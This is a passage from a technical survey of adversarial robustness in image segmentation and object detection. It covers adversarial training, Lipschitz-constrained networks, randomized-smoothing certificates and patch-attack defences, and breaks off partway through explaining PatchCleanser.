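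Epoch counts make the contrast with ImageNet classifiers look clearer than it is, because the datasets differ so much in size. Training for 50 epochs on ImageNet uses about 64 million attacked images, while 50 epochs on the VOC segmentation training set, which has only about 10,000 images, use about half a million. The two-step attack did produce a robust model after 300 epochs, so it is not too weak in principle. Some of the difficulty that Croce and colleagues attribute to segmentation may therefore come from the small dataset.

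Using more attack steps in training helped most when the test budget was larger than the training budget. With a robust backbone, going from two steps to five added 4.1 points of mIoU at 4/255 and 13.6 at 8/255. For detectors, free adversarial training seemed to do as well as ten-step PGD, but that comparison used 20-step attacks, which might have missed a difference that SEA would reveal.

ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, is much harder. After 128 epochs with two attack steps and an ordinary backbone, a UPerNet kept 0.4% pixel accuracy at 4/255. With five steps, the choice of backbone made the following difference:

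| Model | Backbone at the start | Epochs | Clean mIoU (%) | mIoU at 4/255 (%) | mIoU at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | Ordinary | 128 | 26.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | Robust | 32 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 5.0 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | Robust | 128 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 |
| Segmenter, ViT-S | Ordinary | 128 | 26.8 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Segmenter, ViT-S | Robust | 32 | 26.0 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
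| Segmenter, ViT-S | Robust | 128 | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 |

The robust backbone made both models more robust with a quarter of the training, but lowered clean mIoU by slightly less than one point. After the full 128 epochs, it improved clean mIoU too. The best of these models still loses nearly half of its mIoU at 4/255, and most of the rest at 8/255. Croce and colleagues believe these were the first robust models for ADE20K.

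PSPNet, an older design, also became partly robust when its training started from a robust backbone. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the same architecture as the DDC-AT models that had failed under SEA, it kept 47.7% mIoU on VOC at 4/255. At 8/255, it kept 11.2%, compared with 34.6% for the UPerNet. The training also differed from that of DDC-AT in other ways, including the number of attack steps, so the robust backbone explains only part of the improvement.

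On VOC, a segmentation model with an ordinary backbone caught up with one that had a robust backbone when it trained for long enough, whereas Li and colleagues' detectors with ordinary backbones levelled off far below those with robust ones. The robust backbone therefore mainly saves training time for segmentation, while for detection it also seems to raise the robustness a model can reach. The two groups used different backbones, training methods and attacks, so this may not be a real difference between the tasks.

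The approach may also work for harder tasks. Li and colleagues applied their recipe to panoptic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel and separates individual objects. On COCO at 4/255, their model scored 20.6 on the standard quality measure, which runs from 0 to 100. The best earlier model scored 15.9, but under an attack that was probably much weaker. An undefended model scored 12.3 under that attack and 1.5 under the one Li and colleagues used.

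### Limiting sensitivity layer by layer

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist particular attacks. Lébé and colleagues instead built a detector, LipSSD, whose layers cannot amplify a change in the input by much. A function $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image $x$ and change $\delta$. Computing the exact constant of a deep network is infeasible, but the constants of its layers give an upper bound. If layer $i$ can stretch a change by at most $l_i$, the whole network can stretch it by at most

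$$L \le l_1 \times l_2 \times \cdots \times l_n$$

so a network whose layers all have a constant of 1 has a constant of at most 1 itself.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the constant is the largest singular value of $W$. Singular values measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks its input in different directions. Limiting only the largest singular value is enough to satisfy the bound, but the others can become small. If 20 layers each shrink a signal to 80% of its size, about 1% of it is left, and the network learns poorly.

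Lébé and colleagues therefore push all the singular values towards 1. For an ordinary convolution, they arrange the weights in a matrix $M$ and repeat the update

$$M \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2} M - \tfrac{1}{2} M M^{\top} M$$

which turns each singular value $s$ into $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. They also replace the usual activation function with one that sorts small groups of features, which changes their order without changing their size.

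The bound does not cover the whole detector, so LipSSD offers no guarantee about its final boxes. The layers that predict box coordinates are unconstrained, because it is unclear how well networks with constraints can predict numerical values, and non-maximum suppression is unchanged. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the output of each convolution, which improves performance on clean images but loosens the bound.

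The table shows AP50 without adversarial training. The budgets are in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. KITTI contains road scenes with three classes, and LARD contains runways seen from approaching aircraft.

| Dataset and budget | Detector | Clean AP50 (%) | Classification attack (%) | Box attack (%) | Vanishing attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ε = 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
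| VOC, ε = 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| VOC, ε = 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, ε = 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, ε = 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, ε = 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD, ε = 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD, ε = 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD, ε = 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

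On KITTI and LARD, the constraints improved robustness at almost no cost in clean performance. On VOC, they cost 13.6 or 22.1 points. The KITTI and LARD tests also used a small budget. Their images measure 1024 by 1024 pixels, so an ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly, moves each colour value by only about 0.14 brightness steps. (An attacker can concentrate the change in a few places, where it would be larger.)

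Developers can adjust the balance with a single number, the temperature τ, in the classification loss:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\tau f(x),\, y\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. With a low τ, the loss stays high until the correct class leads by a wide margin, and an attacker needs a larger perturbation to close a wide margin. Lowering τ therefore makes the detector more robust and less accurate on clean images. The same trade-off appeared when the attack targeted box positions, even though τ affects only the classification loss.

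Constraints alone did not replace adversarial training. At an ℓ2 budget of 5 on VOC, SLipSSD's AP50 under the classification attack was only 2.7%, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary SSD. Under the mislabelling attack, SLipSSD's AP50 was 13.6%. Training with MTD raised SLipSSD's scores to 13.2% and 53.7%, respectively. An unconstrained SSD trained with MTD did slightly better under the classification attack but much worse under the mislabelling attack, which was not part of the training.

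LipSSD can't use a pretrained backbone, the most effective component of the other robust detectors. The weights of an ordinary or adversarially trained classifier stretch some directions much more than others, and the network relies on those differences. Forcing all the singular values to 1 would erase those differences, so Lébé and colleagues had to train from scratch. They suggest that a backbone trained on ImageNet under the same constraints might close the gap on VOC. The method can't yet be applied to transformers, because nobody has a satisfactory way to limit the Lipschitz constant of their attention layers.

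Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training an ordinary SSD, but the trained detector runs at normal speed. Lébé and colleagues did not compare it with a detector built on a robust backbone, and their ℓ2 results cannot be compared with the ℓ∞ results of Li and colleagues, so it is unclear which approach gives more robustness for the same loss of performance on clean images.

### Encoders that many systems share

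Many newer vision systems use general-purpose encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from pictures paired with text instead of labelled ImageNet photographs. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that weaknesses in such an encoder spread to every system built on it. One attack they list, AnyAttack, targets CLIP's image encoder directly.

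The experiments with ImageNet backbones suggest that robustness might spread in the same way, so a robust shared encoder could benefit many detectors and segmentation models at once. But a high robustness score for the encoder alone would not be enough to show that those models are robust. The Faster R-CNN that started from a robust backbone lost nearly all of the benefit when it was trained at the full learning rate with AdamW, even though its developers used adversarial training throughout. A convincing test would have to attack the finished detector or segmentation model through its own loss, with many small steps.

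## Provable guarantees for labels, boxes and pixels

The scores given so far for robust detectors and segmentation models come from tests against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could still lower them. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the output, or that any change stays within stated bounds, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers have certified classifiers, detectors and segmentation models, though mostly for much smaller perturbations than the usual attack tests allow. The guarantees for detectors are by far the weakest.

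### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its current form in 2019, certifies a single label. According to Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, it was the first method to certify large networks on large images against ℓ2 attacks. It takes an ordinary classifier $f$, runs it on many noisy copies of the image and returns the class that wins the vote:

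$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+G) = c\big)$$

Here $G$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each colour value. The certificate applies to $g$, not $f$, so the guarantee requires taking the vote for every image.

An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If δ is short compared with the noise, the old and new copies are hard to tell apart, so the vote can't change much, whatever the classifier does. More exactly, a class with probability $p$ on the clean image still has a probability of at least

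$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

after any change of ℓ2 length ε. $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The class keeps its majority while this value is above one half, which gives the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and $p = 0.95$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.645 and the radius is about 0.41. *Position* (2025) gives a more general formula that also uses the runner-up's probability, and it certifies a larger radius when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. If the winner has 80% of the votes and the runner-up has 5%, the radius rises from 0.21 to 0.31.

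Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use a small batch of noisy copies to guess the winning class, then a second, larger batch to find a lower bound on $p$ that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. If the bound is not above one half, the classifier abstains. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on $p$ is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, where α is the permitted error rate. At σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the radius is therefore at most 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000.

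*LipNeXt* (2026) criticizes smoothing for its error rate and the computation it requires, and proposes an alternative. Smoothing may certify an image that an attacker can break. This typically happens in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but the paper considers that too many for critical uses. Reducing the error rate takes more runs, and smoothing already needs thousands to tens of thousands per image.

The base classifier must also be accurate on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because ordinary networks are not, and that Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for one earlier method on CIFAR-10, which certified 69.8% of images when the base classifier was trained with noise.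 Without such training it certified 10.2%, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. Both figures are for an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, meaning that the absolute changes to all colour values add up to at most 0.5.

Recent work on ImageNet mostly tries to remove the noise or reduce the sampling. Several groups put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to denoise the image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) treats the denoising process as a sequence of small noisy steps that adapt to the image, and reports better certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a locally linear version of the network. Its developers claim higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification nearly ten times as fast.

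These radii are small compared with the changes allowed in attack tests. An ℓ2 change of 0.41, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, moves each colour value by about a quarter of a brightness step, while an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows 8 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has far fewer values, so the same ℓ2 radius covers any change that moves each value by up to almost two steps.

### Medians for box coordinates

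A detector returns coordinates, and the obvious way to smooth a coordinate is to average it over the noisy copies. Chiang and colleagues explain why this gives a poor certificate. If a coordinate can lie anywhere between $l$ and $u$ and its average is $m$, the guarantee for the attacked average is

$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\tfrac{m-l}{u-l}\Big) \pm \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

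Suppose the image is 1,000 pixels wide and the detector puts the left edge of a box at exactly 500 on every noisy copy. With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.36, the formula guarantees only that the edge stays between 75 and 925. The range is this wide because the formula uses only the average, which would also be 500 if half the copies gave 0 and the other half 1,000. If a coordinate has no upper or lower limit, the formula guarantees nothing.

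Chiang and colleagues take the median instead. Whether a coordinate lies below some threshold is a yes-or-no question, so the bound for a vote applies to it. If 92.5% of the noisy copies put the edge below 505, then after an attack of size 0.36 the share is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.925) - 0.36/0.25\big) = \Phi(1.44 - 1.44) = 0.5$$

so the attacked median can't exceed 505. The same argument from below uses the 7.5th percentile. Each coordinate's median therefore stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of its values on the clean image's noisy copies. If those percentiles are 495 and 505, the edge can move by only 5 pixels, and a few wild predictions make no difference. With a finite sample, the limits have to be slightly wider. For 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence, the upper limit is roughly the 1,900th value in increasing order, where the 92.5th percentile would be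 the 1,850th.

A median makes sense only if the same coordinate describes the same object in every copy, but a detector returns a list of varying length in no fixed order. If a dog appears at the top of the list in half of the copies, every box below it moves down one place, and the percentiles mix the coordinates of different objects. Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the boxes by position and binning them by label and by cell in a 3 by 3 grid. A dog detected in only some copies then doesn't affect the certificate for a car. They fill missing entries with infinity and treat the label as a fifth coordinate, which they certify only if its upper and lower limits are equal. They leave the rest of the detector unchanged, including non-maximum suppression.

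The limits on the four coordinates must then be converted into a guarantee about IoU. Each edge has a lower and an upper limit, which gives $2^4 = 16$ extreme boxes. As long as the limits don't allow the box to collapse, one of these has the lowest IoU with the true box, so checking all 16 is enough. If a prediction matches its object exactly and an attacker can move each edge by up to 3 pixels, the worst case for a 100 by 100 pixel box is a 94 by 94 box, with an IoU of 0.88. For a 20 by 20 box, the worst case is a 14 by 14 box, with an IoU of 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5.

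Certified AP50 counts only boxes that pass this test. To compute precision, Chiang and colleagues divide by the largest number of boxes the detector could report under attack, so possible false alarms also lower precision. They tested a YOLOv3 detector on 5,000 COCO images, using the noise and budget from the example.

| Version of YOLOv3 | Clean AP50 (%) | Certified AP50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 48.7 | – |
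| Smoothed, sorted by objectness, no bins | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Smoothed, sorted by position, both kinds of bin | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| The same, without removing noise first | 9.5 | 0.4 |

Even the best version's AP50 is a third lower on clean images, and its certified AP50 is close to zero. Smoothed versions of Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, which are slightly better detectors on clean images, had a certified AP50 of only 1.7% and 1.5%.

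Chiang and colleagues suspect that the true robustness is much higher than the guarantee. When they attacked the smoothed YOLOv3, its recall fell by only 1.1%. But the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, and similarly weak attacks have made other detectors look more robust than they were. The experiment does show a wide gap between the damage the guarantee allows and the damage attacks have caused so far.

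### Abstaining on uncertain pixels

A segmentation model has no matching problem, because its output always has the same pixels in the same places. Fischer and colleagues considered two direct ways of applying the vote. One treats the whole map as a single class, but then two noisy copies agree only if every pixel has the same label in both, and no map gets a majority. The other holds a vote at each pixel and reports the smallest radius, so one uncertain pixel at the edge of an object leaves the whole image without a useful certificate.

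Their method, SegCertify, leaves such pixels out. It sets a threshold τ, say 0.75, and gives a pixel a label only if one class has a probability above τ. Otherwise the model abstains on that pixel. All the labelled pixels share the same certified radius,

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. Fischer and colleagues state that the output at these pixels can't change at all. Their argument guarantees slightly less. Under attack, the winning class keeps more than half of the votes, but its share may fall below three quarters, so an attacker might still make the model abstain where it had given an answer.

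Testing many pixels at once creates a statistical problem. If each test has an error rate of 0.001, then 100,000 tests could produce about 100 false guarantees. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Suppose all $n$ noisy copies agree on a pixel's class. If the true probability were only 0.75, this would happen with a probability of at most $0.75^n$, so the pixel passes when

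$$0.75^{\,n} \le \frac{0.001}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels. A single pixel needs 25 copies, and each of 100,000 pixels needs 65. For the two million pixels of a full Cityscapes image the number is 75. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so even very large maps need few extra copies.

Pixels on which the copies do not all agree need more copies. If 95 of 100 copies agree, a pixel passes easily when tested alone but fails when tested as one of 100,000, because at least 97 copies must then agree. Fischer and colleagues therefore use the Holm correction, which is less strict but equally valid. It first tests the pixel with the strongest evidence at the Bonferroni level, then relaxes the level as pixels pass. Once 90,000 of 100,000 have passed, the next pixel only has to meet an error rate of 0.001/10,000.

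The number of copies limits how high the threshold τ can be. With 300 copies per Cityscapes image, Fischer and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell slowly as τ rose to 0.92, then dropped suddenly. By the formula above, with τ in place of 0.75, no pixel in a map of two million can pass a threshold higher than about 0.93 with 300 copies, even if all the copies agree.

They tested the method on 100 Cityscapes images, using a network trained with noise of σ = 0.25. The table gives the image scale at which the network ran, but they always certified the full-size map.

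| Image scale | σ | τ | Certified radius | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) | Abstained (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, undefended | – | – | – | 97 | 81 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 88 | 59 | 11 | 93 |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 92 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 86 | 54 | 10 | 76 |
| Quarter | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 83 | 42 | 11 | 229 |
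| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 77 | 38 | 20 | 230 |

At the smallest radius, certification lowered pixel accuracy by 9 points and mIoU by 22. Larger radii require more noise, which the network handles well only if the image is shrunk first, because shrinking averages out some of the noise. Shrinking also blurs small objects, which lowers mIoU. Pascal Context, with 59 classes, was much harder. At full scale and a radius of 0.17, pixel accuracy was 55% and mIoU was 22%, compared with 77% and 42% for the undefended model.

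Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, found that when a pixel's label fluctuates across noisy copies of the image, it often moves between related classes, such as "car" and "truck". Their method certifies such a pixel as "vehicle". It first uses a separate batch of noisy copies to estimate how close the two leading classes are. The closer they are, the coarser the label it tries to certify.

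Because a model could certify everything by labelling it "object", they score each correct label by how specific it is. With $K$ classes in total, a label that covers $m$ of them earns

$$1 - \frac{\ln m}{\ln K}$$

On Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, an exact label scores 1 and a label that covers four classes scores 0.53. The method reduced abstentions from 7.3% to 5.2% of pixels on Cityscapes, and from 21.7% to 14.2% on COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes. The score rose much less, from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff, because the additional pixels it labels get broader labels.

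Abstentions cluster at the edges of objects. On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels and 5.1% of other pixels. This would be expected if an attacker can shift a blurred edge by a pixel within the budget, as in the earlier argument about images that are too close together.

### One distance for the whole output

Certifying each part of the output separately gives no guarantee for the parts where the model abstains. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies the output as a whole. The user chooses a distance between outputs, such as one minus the IoU of two boxes, and the certificate bounds how far an attack can move the output by that measure.

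The method runs the model on many noisy copies of the image and looks for the smallest ball in output space that contains at least half of the results. The centre of this ball is the smoothed output. If a ball of radius $r$ around that centre still contains more than half of the results after any attack within the budget, then the smallest ball for the attacked image has a radius of at most $r$. The first ball contains more than half of the attacked image's results and the second contains at least half, so the two balls must have an output in common. That output is within $r$ of both centres, so the centres are at most $2r$ apart.

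Finding the exact centre can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein use the noisy result with the smallest median distance to the others. This loosens the guaranteed bound to $3r$. The ball must also contain far more than half of the results on the clean image to be sure of containing half of them under attack. With their settings and an attack budget of 2σ, it must contain about 98%, or almost 100% after allowing for sampling error.

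They tested a face detector on portraits from the CelebA dataset. For ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, the median guarantee over 50 images was an IoU of at least 0.8 between the attacked and unattacked boxes. Because of the factor of three, nearly all the noisy copies must have produced boxes that overlapped the central one by at least 93%. This result is far better than the certified AP50 on COCO, but the task is easier because each image yields only one box to compare, and the guarantee is relative to the model's own clean output, which could be wrong. Applying the method to a street scene with many objects would first require defining a distance between two lists of boxes.

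For pixel maps, the distance can be the number of pixels that differ. Kumar and Goldstein argue that this avoids the ambiguous pixels of SegCertify. But the user can't tell from this distance which pixels are safe, and in a later comparison on PASCAL VOC, SegCertify gave a better combination of mIoU and certified radius.

### One attacked image for all the pixels

SegCertify counts the pixels whose labels an attacker could change if it could choose the worst perturbation for each pixel separately. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) obtains a stronger guarantee by accounting for the fact that the attacker must use the same perturbed image for all pixels.

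Knowing each pixel's certified radius is not enough. If two pixels both have a radius of 0.4, then as far as the certificates show, any single change of length 0.5 might break both. A stronger guarantee requires knowing which part of the image each prediction depends on. Schuchardt and colleagues obtain this information by using different noise for different pixels. They divide the image into a grid and, to label the pixels in one cell, add little noise to that cell and more to distant ones. The certificate for prediction $n$ then has the form

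$$\sum_d \frac{\delta_d^2}{s_{n,d}^2} < \big(\Phi^{-1}(p_n)\big)^2$$

where $\delta_d$ is the change to colour value $d$, $s_{n,d}$ is the noise added there and $p_n$ is the winning class's probability. Changes in distant, noisy regions use up little of the allowance on the right.

In a simple example, an image has two halves, with one prediction for each. The noise is 0.25 in a prediction's own half and 1 in the other, and both predictions have a probability of 0.95. An attacker who changes only one half needs a change of length 0.41 to break that half's certificate. Breaking both certificates takes a total length of 0.56. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can therefore break either certificate but not both. The collective certificate guarantees that at least one prediction stays the same, whereas checking the predictions one at a time guarantees nothing.

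For a real image, the smallest number of surviving predictions is found by solving an optimisation problem in which the attacker divides the budget among the grid cells. Simplifying the problem to a linear program quickly gives a valid lower bound on this number. In one setting on PASCAL VOC, the separate certificates gave guarantees up to a radius of 0.45, and the linear program extended this to 1.15.

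The method takes a lot of computation because every cell needs its own noisy copies. With 10,240 copies for each of 15 cells, a U-Net segmentation model reached an mIoU of about 52% and an average certified radius of 0.25. SegCertify, with 10,240 copies in total, reached 46% and 0.24. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave SegCertify the same 153,600 copies, it did better over most of the range. They conclude that the U-Net's predictions depend on nearby pixels enough for the method to help, but not enough to justify the extra sampling. When they forced the model to process each quarter of the image separately, the collective certificate was clearly stronger at the same mIoU.

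### Certificates from the network's own limits

Sampling becomes unnecessary if the network itself can't react strongly to small changes. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* applies to pixel maps the kind of Lipschitz constraint that LipSSD uses in a detector. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, a perturbation of length ε can change all its output scores together by a length of at most $L\varepsilon$. To flip a pixel whose two highest scores differ by $M$, the attacker has to close that difference, which gives the pixel a certified radius of

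$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The limit $L\varepsilon$ applies to the whole map, so the attacker has to divide it among the pixels. Sorting the pixels from least to most robust, an attacker can flip the first $n$ of them only if

$$R_1^2 + R_2^2 + \dots + R_n^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

This makes the certificate collective with almost no extra computation. Suppose every pixel in a 1024 by 1024 map has a radius of 0.001 and the budget is 0.1. No pixel can be certified individually, but the sum shows that the attacker can flip at most 10,000 pixels, about 1% of the map. The bound is still pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker can produce any combination of score changes of the permitted length.

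The paper compares this certificate with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, counting abstentions as errors.

| Radius | Method | Network runs per image | Certified pixel accuracy (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5 | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.3 | 0.1 |
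| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9 | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8 | 63.3 |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times as fast, but SegCertify is more accurate once it has enough copies. With only 60, the correction for a million pixels rules out any threshold above about 0.71, so the evaluator has to add more noise to reach the same radius, which lowers accuracy. When both methods certified the same Lipschitz network on pictures of pets, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 copies to give the better guarantee. On Cityscapes it did well with 120, so its advantage there probably comes from running on a more accurate, unconstrained network.

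The sum can also include only the pixels that matter. For a model that marks polyps in endoscopy images, the researchers certified an upper limit on the share of polyp pixels that an attacker could make it miss. The limit was 61% at a radius of 0.1 and 87% at 0.3. These guarantees are weak, but they measure an error that a surgeon would care about and that is hard to see in pixel accuracy.

Exact verification analyses the network's actual weights, which avoids the conservatism of a Lipschitz bound. It has not scaled to practical segmentation models because its running time usually grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers. Even the best-known verification competitions use segmentation networks with fewer than a million weights.

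Lipschitz certificates are hard to apply to detectors because of the steps that come after the network. Lébé and colleagues name IoU matching, non-maximum suppression and box regression as the obstacles. If two overlapping candidates for the same car score 0.80 and 0.79, non-maximum suppression keeps the first. An attacker who lowers the first score and raises the second by just over 0.005 each makes it keep the second instead, and the reported box may jump by many pixels. The closer the two scores are, the smaller the change needed, so no finite Lipschitz constant can bound the jump. Matching can change just as abruptly when a predicted box overlaps two objects almost equally.

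A classifier's choice of the highest score is also a jump, but a guarantee can handle it by bounding the margin $M$. A detector would need a margin for every comparison that affects its final list of boxes, whether between two scores or between an overlap and its threshold. A single close comparison could prevent the guarantee for a box. Detectors without non-maximum suppression, such as DETR, avoid one of the jumps, but their box coordinates and attention layers are still hard to bound.

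### Radii, copies and running time

The next table puts the methods side by side. The times come from different graphics cards, so only large differences mean much.

| Output | Method | ℓ2 radius | Network runs per image | Time per image | What the certificate guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Randomized smoothing | 0.41 in the example | Thousands to tens of thousands | – | The label stays the same |
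| Boxes, COCO | Median smoothing | 0.36 | 2,000 | 2,000 times the original | AP50 of 4.2% |
| One face box, CelebA | Center smoothing | Up to 0.5 | 20,000 | 1 to 3 minutes | IoU of 0.8 with the clean output (median) |
| Pixels, Cityscapes | SegCertify | 0.17 | 110 | 93 seconds | Pixel accuracy of 88% |
| Pixels, Cityscapes | Lipschitz network | 0.17 | 1 | 0.1 seconds | Pixel accuracy of 77% |

Localized smoothing is the slowest of these methods, at 1,204 seconds for a Cityscapes image with 153,600 copies.

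SegCertify needs fewer copies than a typical certificate for a single label, even though it makes two million predictions, because it fixes the radius in advance and only has to show that the probability for each pixel exceeds a moderate threshold. Certifying the largest radius for a label means proving a probability very close to 1, which takes many more copies. SegCertify's running time comes mainly from the size of the images and the statistical tests, and the tests alone take about 30 seconds per image.

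The radii look similar across tasks but mean different things. An ℓ2 change of 0.17 moves each colour value by less than a fiftieth of a brightness step if it is spread evenly over a full Cityscapes image, or moves a single colour value by 43 steps if it is concentrated there. Both changes are far smaller overall than an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 or a printed patch, which needs a different kind of certificate.

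Certified segmentation keeps most of its pixel accuracy, while certified detection keeps less than a tenth of its AP50. Part of this difference comes from how the two are scored. A pixel only needs a stable label, whereas a box needs a stable label, four stable coordinates and a limit on false alarms elsewhere in the image. Training also differed. Fischer and colleagues trained their segmentation network on noisy images, while Chiang and colleagues put a separate denoiser in front of an off-the-shelf detector. Removing that denoiser cut certified AP50 to a tenth, so a detector trained on noisy images might do considerably better. In 2026, Lébé and colleagues still described certified defences for detectors as being at an early stage.

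## Patch attacks and the defences against them

Much of the research on attacking detectors uses a different threat model from the one in the previous sections. The attacker may change only a small area of the image, the patch, but can give its pixels any colours. A patch is easy to see, but attackers can print it and stick it on a car or a road sign, so they don't need access to the camera's data.

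To write this down, let $r$ be a map that is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is

$$x' = (1-r) \odot x + r \odot z$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $z$ can be any picture. The threat model specifies which maps $r$ the attacker may choose, for instance every square that covers 2% of the image, in any position.

A square patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image measures about 32 by 32 pixels. Turning it from black to white changes 3,072 colour values by the full range. With values scaled from 0 to 1, this change has an ℓ2 length of about 55, compared with about 12 for changing every value in the image by 8/255. Neither threat model includes the other, because a patch can change a pixel by more than 8/255 and the small perturbation can alter every pixel in the image.

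A printed patch also has to work from different distances and in changing light. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch on it. The patch had no effect on an ordinary YOLO detector between 20 and 12 metres. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, but in only 46% at closer range.

### How a patch reaches beyond its own area

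A patch can affect the detection of an object that it doesn't touch, because each feature inside a network depends on a whole region of the image, called its receptive field. The receptive field grows with every layer. If it is $w$ pixels wide and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the patch can alter features at up to

$$p + w - 1$$

positions across the image. After ten layers of 3 by 3 filters, the receptive field is 21 pixels wide, and a 32-pixel patch reaches 52 positions. In a deep network, the receptive field can cover most of the picture, so features at the position of a distant pedestrian may also depend on the patch. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN are harder to attack than one-stage detectors such as YOLOv4, and they attribute this partly to smaller receptive fields.

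Most early certified defences for classifiers used small receptive fields so that a patch could corrupt only a few features, but this also limited what each feature could recognise. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the best of these defences had a clean accuracy of about 55% on ImageNet, compared with 80% to 90% for undefended classifiers.

### Double masking for classifiers

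PatchCleanser works with any classifier because it changes only the image. It covers part of the image with a mask and classifies what is left, then repeats this with the mask in other positions. The masks overlap enough that one of them always hides the whole patch. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, a 6 by 6 grid of 64-pixel square masks is enough.

If all 36 predictions agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If they disagree, it checks the predictions that differ from the majority one at a time. For each, it keeps the mask that produced the prediction and adds every possible second mask. If all of these two-mask predictions agree, it returns their label. Otherwise it tries the next differing prediction. If none passes, it returns the majority label.

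The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose this holds for a picture of a bird, and an attacker adds a patch to make the classifier answer "plane":

1. One of the first masks hides the patch, so at least one prediction is "bird". If all the predictions agree, they must agree on "bird".
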